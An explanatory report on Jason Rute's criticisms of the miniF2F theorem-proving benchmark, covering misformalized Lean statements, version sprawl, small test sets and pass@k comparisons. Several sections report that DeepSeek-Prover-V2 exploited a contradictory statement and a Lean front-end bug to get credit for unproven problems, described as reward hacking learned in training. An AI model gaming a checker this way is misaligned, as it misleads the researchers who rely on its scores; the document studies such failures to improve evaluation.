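# Jason Rute's critiques of the miniF2F benchmark and of formal mathematics evaluations

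## What is miniF2F, and what did Jason Rute say when it appeared?

miniF2F is a set of 488 competition and school mathematics problems, written in formal languages that a computer can check. Researchers use it to measure AI systems that prove theorems, and it became the usual test in that field. Stanislas Polu, then a researcher at OpenAI, announced the first version on 10 May 2021 in *MiniF2F* (2021), a thread on the Zulip forum where users of the proof assistant Lean meet. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, replied the same day with a welcome and a good many cautions. He has continued to criticise the benchmark since then, mostly on the same forum.

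### How a Lean benchmark works

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a program writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a computer checks every step. The theorem's statement and its proof are separate pieces of code, and a benchmark depends on the difference between them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the blog Xena, illustrated this difference in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The definition compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, which makes a = b = c = 0 a counterexample. Lean would reject any attempted proof of the statement, but it doesn't check whether a statement matches the theorem its writer intended.

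In a benchmark, the evaluator supplies the statement and the AI has to supply the proof. One miniF2F problem concerns two real numbers a and b with a² + b² = 2, and the task is to prove that ab ≤ 1. In Lean 3, the version in use in 2021, the AI starts from this:

```
theorem algebra_sqineq_2unitcircatblt1
  (a b : ℝ)
  (h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2) :
  a * b ≤ 1 :=
begin
  sorry
end
```

The long word after `theorem` is only a name. The brackets introduce the two numbers and the assumption, labelled h₀, and the conclusion comes after the last single colon. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The AI has to replace it with something that Lean accepts, and here one line is enough:

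```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

`nlinarith` is a tactic, a small program that constructs part of a proof. It tries to derive the goal by adding and multiplying known inequalities. The hints, in square brackets, are that the squares of a, b and a − b are never negative. Only the last hint is needed. Expanding (a − b)² ≥ 0 gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab. The left side equals 2 by assumption, so ab ≤ 1. The tactic turns this argument into a detailed low-level proof, which Lean accepts only if its kernel, the small core of the system, verifies it.

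A score is the share of statements for which the AI found a proof that passed. No human has to mark the answers, so a prover can attempt each problem many times. Developers usually report pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

### What miniF2F contains

Polu described the benchmark as a stepping stone towards the IMO Grand Challenge, a project to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). "F2F" stands for "formal to formal", meaning that the AI receives a formal statement and must produce a formal proof. Rute understood "mini" to refer to the easier problems that the set also includes. The benchmark was meant to give developers working with different proof assistants a shared test.

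The first version had only 122 problems in Lean. By September 2021, when Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Polu had released the paper *MiniF2F* (2021), the set had grown to 488. It included problems from the IMO and two American school contests, the AMC and the AIME, as well as exercises from high-school and undergraduate courses. It also drew on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition questions in ordinary mathematical language. According to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), the problems taken from MATH were in its algebra and number theory categories. A few problems have a more casual origin. Polu knew of no olympiad that had used the inequality above, for example. His team had used it as a test for some time while working with another proof assistant, Metamath, and it was later included in the set.

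The 488 problems are split evenly into a validation half and a test half, with 244 in each. Developers may use the validation half while they build a prover, even for training, but are supposed to keep the test half for the final score. Every problem has a version in the proof assistants Lean and Metamath. A Metamath proof is a chain of individual lemmas, with no tactics to shorten it. Versions for Isabelle followed in March 2022, and a partial translation into HOL Light covers 165 problems in each half.

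The paper's main baseline was GPT-f, a prover that OpenAI had built on a language model similar to GPT-3. It proved 24.6% of the statements in the Lean test half with one attempt each and 29.2% with eight. Polu put the rate at about 40% on the problems from MATH, so the rest must have been considerably harder for GPT-f. Provers have since solved the whole benchmark, and Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports 100% on both halves for a model that anyone can download.

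### Rute's work and possible interests

Rute came to the subject from mathematical logic. His CV lists research on computable measure theory, and he then worked in data science at CIBO Technologies, a company in Massachusetts. While there, he helped build Lean GPT-f, the prover that set miniF2F's first Lean score. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021), by Han, Rute, Polu and colleagues, describes the prover and its training method, PACT.

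Lean GPT-f searches for proofs using a language model, which receives the current state of a proof, meaning the open goals and available assumptions, and proposes several tactics. A program runs each tactic in Lean, discards those that cause errors, and continues from the partial proof that looks most promising. It stops when no goals remain or when the time or search budget runs out. Human-written proofs to learn from were scarce, so PACT creates extra training exercises from the same proofs. Lean stores each finished proof as a very explicit low-level term, and PACT turns pieces of those terms into exercises such as predicting the next lemma or filling in a hidden part. With this training, the success rate on 3,071 held-out theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main community library, rose from 32% to 48%.

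In March 2021, two months before miniF2F appeared, Rute invited Lean users to a talk and demonstration of the system (*New Technologies in Mathematics Seminar at Harvard*, 2021). According to his résumé, he joined the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab that November. There he worked with Lasse Blaauwbroek, Miroslav Olšák and others on *Graph2Tac* (2024), a prover for the proof assistant Coq that learns to represent new mathematical concepts as they come up. He was still at IBM Research in January 2025, when he gave a talk about AI provers that do well on benchmarks but that few people use. In his slides, *The Last Mile*, he counted himself among "the worst offenders".

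Later in 2025 Rute moved to Mistral, a French company that makes provers. In September, Jiang (2025), in *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI*, named him as a member of the company's new formal mathematics team, which was to build a "state-of-the-art prover". Rute also describes himself on Bluesky as an AI researcher at Mistral. Leanstral is a Mistral product, although its announcement credits the team and names nobody.

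Rute had written a paper with two of miniF2F's three authors, and their baseline used his own method. If these ties affected his comments in May 2021, they probably made him kinder to the benchmark. His later job at Mistral gives him some reason to find fault with the scores of other companies' provers, but this could only affect what he has written since he moved there, four years after those comments.

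### The exchange of May 2021

Rute had wanted something like miniF2F for a while. He knew of no benchmark that could compare Lean GPT-f with DeepHOL, a neural prover for HOL Light, or with the "hammer" in Isabelle, a tool that passes goals to conventional automated provers. He suggested recruiting users of Coq, HOL4 and Mizar to translate the problems into those systems. He also asked for a written account of which problems the authors had chosen and why, and for a public table of results that listed each method's caveats next to its score.

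Rute also asked for simple baselines to show how far Lean's ordinary tactics would get without machine learning, and named eight to try. *MiniF2F* used one of them, `tidy`, which works through a fixed list of tactics at each step, and added four more tactics to its list. This modified `tidy` proved 18.0% of the test half without any training, more than half the 29.2% that *MiniF2F* reported for a large neural network. The mathematician who wrote `tidy` joined the thread to say that it was "embarrassingly bad", having been tuned only on basic category theory, and could be much improved.

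"Every benchmark is flawed, including this one", Rute wrote. His main warning was that people should be careful not to read too much into a score, though he was sure that this would be "impossible in practice". In particular, he cautioned that a good score would not necessarily mean that a system was useful to people who work in Lean. After a quick look, he did not think the problems were typical of what Lean users prove. The inequality above, for example, is self-contained and needs only school algebra, whereas someone extending a library often has to prove facts about new definitions.

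Polu replied on 12 May that he agreed with all of Rute's points, but said the benchmark was meant to evaluate reasoning through mathematics exercises, not to establish how helpful a prover would be to a typical Lean user. For that, he thought a temporal split of a library was the better test: train the system on the library as it stood on some date, then test it on theorems added afterwards. He and Rute had already run such a test with Han and colleagues. Their prover solved 37% of several thousand later additions to Mathlib, compared with 48% of the theorems held out from the original collection. They took the 37% as a sign of strong generalization, which is fair, since some of the new theorems involved definitions the model had never seen. The eleven-point drop still suggests that the choice of test matters, because when held-out theorems come from the same snapshot of a library, closely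 related theorems tend to be in the training data.

The two men hardly disagreed, then, about miniF2F's usefulness. The risk was that readers would treat a miniF2F score as a measure of general ability, and later results suggest that this risk was real. The Leanstral model that proves every miniF2F problem completes 28.9% of tasks at the first attempt, and 43.2% within eight attempts, on a test that Mistral AI built from actual contributions to a project formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem.

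Rute and Polu disagreed more about comparisons between proof assistants. Rute pointed out that a theorem might be easier for GPT-f in Lean than in Metamath simply because Lean has different libraries and more automation, so comparing two provers would also compare the tools around them. Polu agreed but didn't see this as a problem, because he thought applying one method to several systems and measuring the results was an interesting experiment in its own right. In Metamath, GPT-f proved 1.6% of the test problems within eight attempts, about an eighteenth of its rate in Lean, and the paper attributes the gap to Lean's automation. To prove the inequality in Lean, for example, the model has to choose a tactic and suggest some hints, while in Metamath it has to find every algebraic step. The gap doesn't undermine the experiment Polu had in mind, which keeps the method roughly the same and changes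 the system. But it does mean, as Rute argued, that a score in Lean and a score in Metamath reveal very little about which of two AI models reasons better.

Rute also worried about overfitting, meaning that developers would fit their provers to these particular problems. The test set then had only about 50 problems, so one extra proof raised the score by two percentage points. He expected little trouble from systems that learned from separate data, but wondered whether he was being too optimistic, since even a casual look at so few problems could influence how someone designed a prover. He worried more about people writing a tactic specifically for problems of this kind, where it would take "a lot of self-restraint" not to study the test theorems. The test set's growth to 244 problems reduced the weight of each to about 0.4 points, but developers could still look at the test statements, which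 were public, some with proofs attached. The modified `tidy` is a mild example of fitting a prover to the benchmark. Polu explained that his team had added those four tactics because they worked well on the sort of problems in miniF2F. That is harmless in a baseline, since a stronger baseline makes the comparison fairer, but it would be harder to excuse in a system competing for the top score.

Rute reread his comments the next day and thought they might have seemed too negative. He called miniF2F "a great start" and asked for more problems and more variety. He added that formal statements were valuable for training and testing even without proofs, and that people who could not train a large model could still do AI research by building datasets. He recalled that Lean GPT-f had begun when he and Han combined datasets they had been preparing separately. Polu described the benchmark as a prototype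 and hoped that other laboratories and users of other proof assistants would help finish it.

Nobody in the exchange asked whether the formal statements matched the original problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) later reported discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the problems.

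## How can an AI be credited with a problem it has not solved?

An AI can get credit for a problem it hasn't solved in two ways. The formal statement may not match the original problem, so the AI's proof is valid but proves the wrong thing. Or the statement may be fine but the proof incomplete, and the testing software accepts it anyway. In spring 2025, Lean users found a miniF2F proof of each kind, both from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released.

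### Wrong statements

A prover gets undeserved credit for proving a misformalized statement that is vacuously true or too easy. Misformalized statements can also be false or needlessly hard, which lowers provers' scores.

One miniF2F problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 for any real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. The formal statement is false because it writes the cube root as r^(1/3). For negative r, Mathlib's power function returns half the cube root of |r|, which is positive, instead of the negative root taught at school. Some negative numbers therefore satisfy the assumption. If t is the cube root of |r|, the assumption becomes t/2 + 2/t = 3, and t = 3 + √5 is a solution. But r³ + 1/r³ is negative whenever r is, so it can't be 5778. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement is false, so no prover could have solved it.

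The best-known vacuous statement is `mathd_algebra_275`. The problem says that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, is 1/5, and asks for the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. Squaring the equation and multiplying by 11² gives the answer, 121/25. In Lean, the assumption was:

```
(h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5)
```

The symbol ℝ marks 11 as a real number, but nothing marks the 1 and the 4 in the exponent, so Lean treated them as natural numbers. Division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so 1/4 equals 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, and 1 to any power is still 1, the assumption amounts to 1 = 1/5. Any statement follows from a false assumption, including the desired answer.

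DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used this contradiction and got credit for the problem. Kimina-Prover, from the company Moonshot AI and the non-profit Numina, didn't find it and got none. Thomas Zhu found the error and reported it on 1 May 2025 in Rute's thread *ProverBench* (2025). Neither team had noticed it, although another company, Harmonic, had already fixed it in its own copy of miniF2F. Zhu suspected that DeepSeek's model had learned during training to look for such errors, but a single case can't establish that.

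A formal statement can also be too easy because the person who formalized it left out part of the problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality holds. miniF2F kept only the inequality. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the second part, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could no longer solve the problem.

Deming Xu gave an example of a needlessly hard statement, which asks for a proof that x = 3/4 given that 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53. On paper, nobody worries about values of x that make a denominator zero. Lean defines division by zero to be 0, so a formal proof has to rule out x = −3 and other such values. Xu failed to get DeepSeek's model to prove the statement, then found a proof that handles these cases one by one.

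Experts don't always agree on what makes a statement faithful. Joseph Myers, who formalizes olympiad problems, adds an assumption that denominators are not zero, unless this is obvious. Ospanov and colleagues removed three assumptions of this kind from another miniF2F problem, because contestants had not been given them and they made the proof easier. Any count of faulty statements therefore depends partly on the conventions of the person counting.

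### The reviews of CombiBench and ProverBench

Rute complained that new benchmarks kept repeating miniF2F's mistakes, and two releases in one week gave him plenty of evidence. On 28 April 2025, *CombiBench* (Liu, 2025) announced a set of 100 combinatorics problems from the Kimina team. Rute asked what the team had done to catch mistranslations. Zhengying Liu, another member of the team, replied that at least two people had reviewed every problem, but that errors were "still very hard to avoid".

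Rute looked at the first three problems the next day and counted "2.5 errors". One problem is to prove that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. The formal statement was false because it didn't require the 997 points to be distinct, and if they all coincide, there is only one midpoint. Another formal statement had a contradictory assumption, because it required every member of a group to be connected to itself in a type of graph that forbids this. The half error was an inconsistent definition that Rute thought was harmless.

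Myers also checked several olympiad problems, which he knew well from having coordinated their marking. Some used the wrong distance because they represented points as pairs of real numbers, for which Mathlib uses the larger of the two coordinate differences instead of the straight-line distance. Myers came to believe that almost all of the benchmark's problems were wrong. He was extrapolating from problems he had chosen himself, but Rute had started at the top of the list and found errors almost as often. The benchmark's makers corrected the errors Rute had reported and promised to go through every problem.

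At least one contradiction in CombiBench helped a prover. DeepSeek later described how its model had used it, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains where it came from. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word and its shortest period N, the smallest shift that leaves the word unchanged. The formal statement assumes that no number below N is a period. This assumption can't hold, because zero is below N and a shift of zero leaves every word unchanged.

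ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its new prover, has 325 problems. Rute again asked about quality control and soon found two faults. One problem was false even in English. In it, a polynomial P of degree n has a value at each integer i from 0 to n equal to the remainder when i is divided by 2, and P(n + 1) is supposed to be 1 whenever n is even. But if n is 0, P is the constant 0, so P(1) is 0. The other fault was in a calculus problem. Textbooks add "+ C" to an integral to stand for an unspecified constant, but the formal statement let C be any number, so it could be true only if one quantity equaled infinitely many different numbers.

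Niels Voss examined three more problems and found all three false. The first is that every real number has infinitely many close approximations by positive fractions, which fails for −2. The second uses the variable z where it had not been declared, and Lean silently treated it as a new, unrelated number. The third is a rule for prime numbers that fails for 2.

Alex Meiburg noticed a more widespread flaw. Many files stated a problem's assumptions as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. In one of these problems, T is a particular function with T(1, 0) = 3, but the axiom in the file says that this equation holds for every function of the same type. Applied to the function that is always 0, the axiom gives 0 = 3, and from that a prover can prove anything. Meiburg estimated that roughly a third of the dataset contained axioms. These need not all be contradictory, since Zhu pointed out that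 some only carried the result of part (a) of a problem over to part (b). Ammanamanchi and colleagues later counted 199 axioms in ProverBench, which is compatible with Meiburg's estimate because a file can contain several.

Rute thought contradictory axioms might have inflated DeepSeek's own score on ProverBench. DeepSeek had not released its proofs for that benchmark, so nobody outside the company could check.

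### The incomplete proof

In Andy Jiang's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), Wang Jingting pointed out on 1 May that two proofs printed in DeepSeek's paper seemed to prove nothing of substance. The Kimina team ran one of them through its checker, which classed it as incomplete. Pietro Monticone then found another incomplete proof among the miniF2F solutions DeepSeek published.

Zhu and others traced the cause to Lean's front end, the part that reads a file and reports errors and warnings. In the version DeepSeek used, which was about ten months old, the front end could sometimes fail to warn that a proof had a gap. The theorem then never reached the kernel. DeepSeek's software apparently counted a proof as complete if there was no warning. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault.

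Rute at first called this a "soundness bug". Patrick Massot, a mathematician who works with Lean, objected that the term refers specifically to a fault in the kernel, and the kernel had accepted nothing here. He thought the main failure was that DeepSeek hadn't checked whether the kernel accepted the proofs. Rute changed his wording and apologised for being "too sensationalist".

Massot was right about the term, but Rute's other suspicion, that the model had discovered the fault and learned to use it, was better supported. Zhu first thought the resemblance between the bad proofs was a coincidence, then took back much of what he had said when he saw that they relied on the same fault. DeepSeek acknowledged in its revised paper that the smaller model had used the fault to pass several problems. This is a known risk of reinforcement learning, the training method DeepSeek used. Training rewards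 whatever the checker accepts, so a model that stumbles on a gap in the checker will tend to use it again.

On 5 May, Rute (2025) correctly predicted in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that the miniF2F score would change by only one problem. DeepSeek had published proofs for 217 of the 244 test problems and 222 of the 244 validation problems. Several forum members rechecked them with different tools and found only one incomplete proof, in the validation half. Removing it lowers the validation score from 91.0% to 90.6% and leaves the headline test score at 88.9%. DeepSeek later withdrew the proof from its published files.

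`mathd_algebra_275`, however, is in the test half. Without credit for that problem, the test score would be 88.5%. The outside checks could not have caught the fault, because the proof was valid. The difference between the two faults was just as clear on PutnamBench, a harder benchmark. All 49 of DeepSeek's proofs there passed an independent check, but two proved statements that errors had made much too easy.

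### How Rute wanted people to check proofs and statements

In his summary, Rute recommended several checks on proofs, because each can miss something. The first is to compile every proof. The second is to list the axioms each proof depends on and allow only Lean's three standard ones. This would have exposed DeepSeek's incomplete proof, but only indirectly, because Lean would have given an error that the theorem didn't exist. The third is to export the finished proofs and have the kernel recheck them. Rute called this "the gold standard", but noted that it would not have caught the fault by itself, since the bad theorem was never there to export. The last is to compare the submitted theorem with the original statement. Xu showed why this matters by redefining the square-root symbol in a Lean file so that √2 = 2 became provable.

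Rute wanted the Lean community to support a standard tool that combined these checks. The community has since released one, `comparator`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe it as an important step that doesn't yet solve every problem.

Statements are harder to check than proofs because no kernel can verify that a formal statement means the same as the English problem. Rute advised benchmark makers to check whether each problem is true in English and then whether it is true as translated. He listed common traps, such as missing conditions, division by zero, the case n = 0, and objects that must be distinct though the English doesn't say so. Subtraction is another trap, because Lean gives 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. He also suggested using a prover to look for errors by trying to disprove each statement or derive a contradiction from its assumptions. DeepSeek had done this when it prepared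 problems for its first prover, and Rute was surprised that it hadn't done so for its own benchmark.

The surest way to check the formal statements is to write a proof of each one privately. Rute blamed CombiBench's errors partly on the lack of such proofs, but he soon conceded that asking for all of them may have been too ambitious. Myers agreed that the method works very well, but said that even a combinatorics problem that isn't especially hard can require 1,000 lines of Lean or more.

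Language models are a cheaper alternative, but they raise false alarms and miss real errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for six types of error in 92 problems with known faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, an AI judge approved about 97% of the Lean translations that a model called Herald had made of miniF2F problems, whereas human experts accepted 66%. A model can help reviewers decide where to look first, but a person who knows Lean still has to make the final judgement.

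### What later audits found

Later evidence suggests that incomplete proofs are rare and wrong statements are common. *ProofGate*, an audit by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 635 published miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`. All 438 DeepSeek proofs passed the strictest check, as did 186 of Kimina's 197. The other 11 are not necessarily wrong, but they used a tactic that requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. DeepSeek first published 439 proofs, so the audit probably came after the company had withdrawn the bad one.

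Yang and colleagues also tried to audit a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, but its published "proofs" were the original statements with `sorry` still in place of a proof, so outsiders can't verify its score from the release. They estimated that 15.2% of the statements for DeepSeek's test problems don't match the original problem. The estimate is rough because it comes from a program that compares texts for similarity, but it is close to the rate that human experts found in another study.

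Ospanov and colleagues compared all 488 problems with their English versions by hand, corrected more than 300 Lean statements, and supplied proofs for the new versions. In the original set, they found 16 unprovable statements, 88 simplified ones and another 81 that were "excessively simplified".

They also tested what happens when an AI starts from the English problem, as a contestant would. One model translated each problem into Lean, human experts checked the translation, and a prover then tried to prove the result. With the best translator and the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Lean accepted proofs for 69.7% of the original test problems. The figure fell to 40.2% when they gave no credit for oversimplified versions. With their corrected problems, the figures were 63.5% and 60.2%, so the corrections removed most of the undeserved credit.

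Ammanamanchi and colleagues (June 2026) used programs to search for faults in 13 versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F, ProverBench and CombiBench. The programs look for known hazards, such as a denominator that might be zero, and warn of any they can't prove harmless. They produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the computer also certified the fault, for example by finding a counterexample.

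Neither number is a count of faulty problems, because the same problem can appear in several versions, and 13 of the 55 warnings the researchers examined by hand were false alarms. Half of the 398 certified faults are the axioms in ProverBench, and only 36, including repeats, are in the seven versions of miniF2F. On the other hand, the programs can't check whether a statement has the intended meaning, so they miss most of what Ospanov and colleagues corrected.

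The two papers also contradict each other. The programs reported three counterexamples in each of Ospanov and colleagues' corrected versions, for which complete proofs are supposed to exist. A statement can't have both a proof and a counterexample, so either one of the papers contains an error or they used different files.

### Would corrections raise the scores?

Rute guessed that miniF2F had more false statements than vacuous ones. If so, a prover could score higher on a corrected set, because it would gain more from the repaired false statements than it would lose on the repaired vacuous ones.

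None of the audits settles the guess. Ospanov and colleagues report 16 unprovable statements, which roughly indicates how many are false, but their comparison doesn't count vacuous statements separately. Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified 13 faults in an early Lean 4 version of miniF2F. Five were counterexamples, and the other 8, which they don't break down, may include vacuous statements. Their search for counterexamples mainly tries small whole numbers, so it would probably miss false statements about real numbers, such as the one about cube roots.

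There is better evidence on whether corrections raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements from four datasets. Two provers that had solved none of them before then solved three and two. Ospanov and colleagues ran five provers on the whole of miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem, and all five scored lower on the corrected version. The results for the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 show why:

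| Statements in the test half | Number | Solved in the original | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| Whole test half | 244 | 179 | 166 |

The prover gained 5 problems from the repaired statements and lost 17 that had been too easy. Rute had weighed false statements against vacuous ones, but statements that were too easy outnumbered the unprovable ones by more than six to one. His prediction could still be right if only false and vacuous statements were repaired. The 5 extra problems would then add about two percentage points to this prover's score, minus whatever it lost on vacuous statements such as `mathd_algebra_275`.

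## Why can two miniF2F scores often not be compared?

Two miniF2F scores can be compared fairly only if both provers attempted the same problems, in the same formal wording, with a similar amount of computing. Often at least one of these conditions is not met. In March 2023, Rute complained in his thread *Paper* (2022) that it was "really hard to compare any 2 neural automated theorem provers", because developers used different data, test problems and amounts of computing. By 2025 there were several versions of miniF2F, so even scores on this shared benchmark could come from different test problems.

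### How the versions multiplied

*MiniF2F* promised in 2021 that the statements in its first release would stay the same, apart from corrections, and asked researchers to name the release they used. But it didn't set up a formal process for submitting results, and nobody took charge of the benchmark when Lean users moved to Lean 4, which can't read Lean 3 files.

The Hoskinson Center, a group for formal mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, translated the statements automatically. Rute later called the result "poor quality" and thought the center probably shouldn't have released it. Kaiyu Yang, who had worked on the theorem-proving toolkit LeanDojo, repaired some of the statements by hand. Yang made the repaired copy public because LeanDojo could not process private repositories. Yang did not intend to publish a benchmark, but other researchers began to use the copy. Yang explained this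 in July 2024 in Sid's thread *Aristotle* (2024) and was "quite surprised" at the copy's popularity. A notice on Reservoir's *miniF2F-lean4* page now warns users not to expect regular maintenance.

Three organizations made their own versions of miniF2F. Google DeepMind uses its version, also called *MiniF2F*, to evaluate its prover AlphaProof.

| Version | What changed | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
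| Original, in Lean 3 | – | GPT-f and other early provers |
| Hoskinson Center | Automatic translation into Lean 4 | Yang, as a starting point |
| Yang | Some statements repaired by hand | Probably most Lean 4 papers by mid-2024 |
| Harmonic | Statements rewritten in Lean 4 and corrected; problems divided differently | Harmonic |
| Numina | Five repairs to the copy from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and more later | Kimina-Prover |
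| Google DeepMind | Separate automatic translation; known false statements removed, many others strengthened | AlphaProof |

Even the people who maintained a version could be wrong about its contents. On 1 May 2025, Mert Ünsal, who worked on Kimina-Prover, thought that Numina's version included all of Harmonic's corrections, but it still had the faulty `mathd_algebra_275`, which Harmonic had fixed. Numina accepted a correction the same day, so scores from April and late May could be based on different statements even if both papers cited Numina's version. Rute wrote in the same discussion, "The wild west of minif2f is really hurting this field".

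In September 2024 Rute asked whether anyone had run one prover on both Yang's and Harmonic's versions, and nobody in the thread had. Ospanov and colleagues later ran a similar test with two versions of their own. The first, v2s, corrects the statements but keeps them close to the original difficulty. The second, v2c, restores the competition form, so a prover has to find the answer, or pick it from the options, whenever contestants had to.

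In their tests that started from the English problems, the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 69.7% on the original test half and 55.7% on v2c. A small Kimina model scored 60.2% on the original and 56.1% on v2c, where it was one problem ahead of DeepSeek's model. These figures count every proof that Lean accepted. With a different translator, DeepSeek's model led by four points on v2c, so the change in ranking may not be reliable. The 14-point drop for DeepSeek's model is still larger than many gaps between competing provers.

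### The dispute over Aristotle

In June 2024, Harmonic announced that its first prover, Aristotle, had scored 83% on miniF2F. For this score, Aristotle could pass simple subproblems to a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas and solves equations. When it had to write the full proof in Lean, it scored 63%. In July, Harmonic's *One month in* reported 90%, without saying whether Aristotle had used computer algebra.

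None of these scores came from the standard test half. Harmonic had redivided the 488 problems into 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing. All three scores appear to come from the new validation set, where they correspond to 40, 30 and 43 solved problems. Harmonic then compared these scores with other provers' scores on the original validation half.

In June, Rute thought that parts of the announcement "frankly look suspicious". Harmonic had published no paper and had not said how many attempts Aristotle made. It had changed many statements and seemed to have trained Aristotle on hand-written proofs of miniF2F problems. Rute asked for a paper, the number of attempts and the new problem set, or at least a list of its test problems. He also liked the idea of using computer algebra and could believe it worked well. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who works on Mathlib, pointed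 out that everyone had wanted better statements, so the changes were good news if Harmonic shared them.

Rute raised more objections after Harmonic published the new validation set in July. Harmonic had kept the name "MiniF2F" for a different set of problems, and he expected "so much confusion". It had also renamed the problems, which made it hard to find the same ones in Isabelle or in another Lean version. And it was still comparing scores from two different validation sets.

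Aidan Swope of Harmonic replied the same day that both small sets were random samples, so they gave Aristotle no advantage, although scores on so few problems would vary more. Swope added that Harmonic had wanted to test on unseen problems, whereas earlier teams had trained on the validation set. Rute answered that those teams had used the validation half to tune settings and for reinforcement learning, which needs no human-written proofs. He added that many validation problems had no such proofs, and that the test half already existed for testing on unseen problems. Swope said that Harmonic preferred not to train on validation problems at all, and that hand-written proofs were by then a "vanishing fraction" of its data.

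Swope added the original problem names to the dataset within an hour of that first reply. Two days later Harmonic released the training and test sets, except for three training statements it had not yet repaired. It kept its proofs private, which addressed Rute's worry that they would leak into other models' training data. By then Rute's feelings had gone "from suspicion to mere annoyance". The paper took more than a year, and Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* introduced it as the company's first technical report.

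Swope was right that a random sample does not favor easy problems, but the choice of problems was only one of the differences. Harmonic had also reworded statements and trained on hundreds of problems from the same collection. Harmonic could not simply run Aristotle on the standard test afterwards, because only 96 of the 488 problems were outside the training set, so at least 148 of the 244 original test problems were in it. `mathd_algebra_275` is one of them.

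### What 48 problems can show

Small test sets make scores less certain. If a prover solves a share p of n problems, and the problems are a random sample of similar ones, the score's standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 83%, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points with 48 problems and 2.4 with 244. With 48 problems, the range within two standard errors of Aristotle's 83% is about 72% to 94%.

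The highest miniF2F score that Rute knew of in May 2024 was 52%, which DeepSeek's first prover had reached on the standard test half. Aristotle with computer algebra scored 31 points higher. Chance can't plausibly explain a lead that large, so Aristotle probably did better on its problems than DeepSeek's prover would have. Aristotle's Lean-only score of 63% is the fairer comparison, and luck could easily produce its 11-point lead, which is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference.

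Aristotle's score rose from 83% to 90% because it solved three more problems. If it attempted the same 48 problems both times, an easier selection can't explain the rise, but three problems are still weak evidence of progress.

The mix of problems also matters more in a small set. *MiniF2F* balanced its two halves by source and difficulty, with 20 IMO problems in each. The same proportion would give about four in a set of 48, and Harmonic's validation set had three. In a set of that size, one problem is worth about two percentage points, as it was in the test set of May 2021.

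### What pass@k leaves out

DeepSeek's 52% was also hard to compare with other scores because it was a "cumulative" result, and the paper did not explain the term. In Huajian Xin's thread *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), Rute listed four things it might mean. Xin, one of the prover's developers, replied that DeepSeek had counted a problem as solved if any version of the model had solved it in any of the paper's experiments. One of these experiments involved 65,536 attempts per problem, which Rute estimated at about three hours per theorem. He didn't consider it cheating to combine different models, but he warned of an "arms race" in which teams would raise their scores by spending more on computing.

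Some arithmetic shows how much extra attempts can add. If a prover has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The expected pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Suppose that prover A has a 50% chance on half the problems and a 1% chance on the other half, while prover B has a 3% chance on every problem:

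| Attempts per problem (k) | Prover A | Prover B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 21.6% |
| 32 | 63.8% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 95.2% |

Prover A's score more than triples although the model hasn't changed. Developers can therefore choose a k that makes their prover look good, and Rute thought that everyone set k as high as they could to claim a record. Numina once reported a result on another benchmark at k = 192. Ünsal explained in Mantas Baksys's thread *Kimina Prover Preview* (2025) that the team had run 64 attempts, then added 128 more to beat the record by a better margin.

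Even when papers state k, their scores may not be comparable, because an "attempt" has no fixed size. For DeepSeek's first prover, an attempt was one complete proof. For GPT-f in *MiniF2F*, it was a search that could explore 128 partial proofs and try 16 tactics on each, or 2,048 tactics in all. In Quinn's thread *chart minif2f progress over time* (2024), Rute compared three imaginary provers. One attempt by a tree search that calls the large model GPT-4 at every step might use about as much computing as 100 attempts by GPT-4 without a search. A hundred tree searches with a small model might use far less than either. He noted later that models which "think" at length before answering also use more computing per attempt.

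The measure can confuse specialists too. In November 2022, in his thread *Maintaining Papers with Code for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), Rute assumed that the extra attempts were a way to average out noise and concluded that scores at k = 8 and k = 64 were directly comparable. He corrected himself about 20 minutes later.

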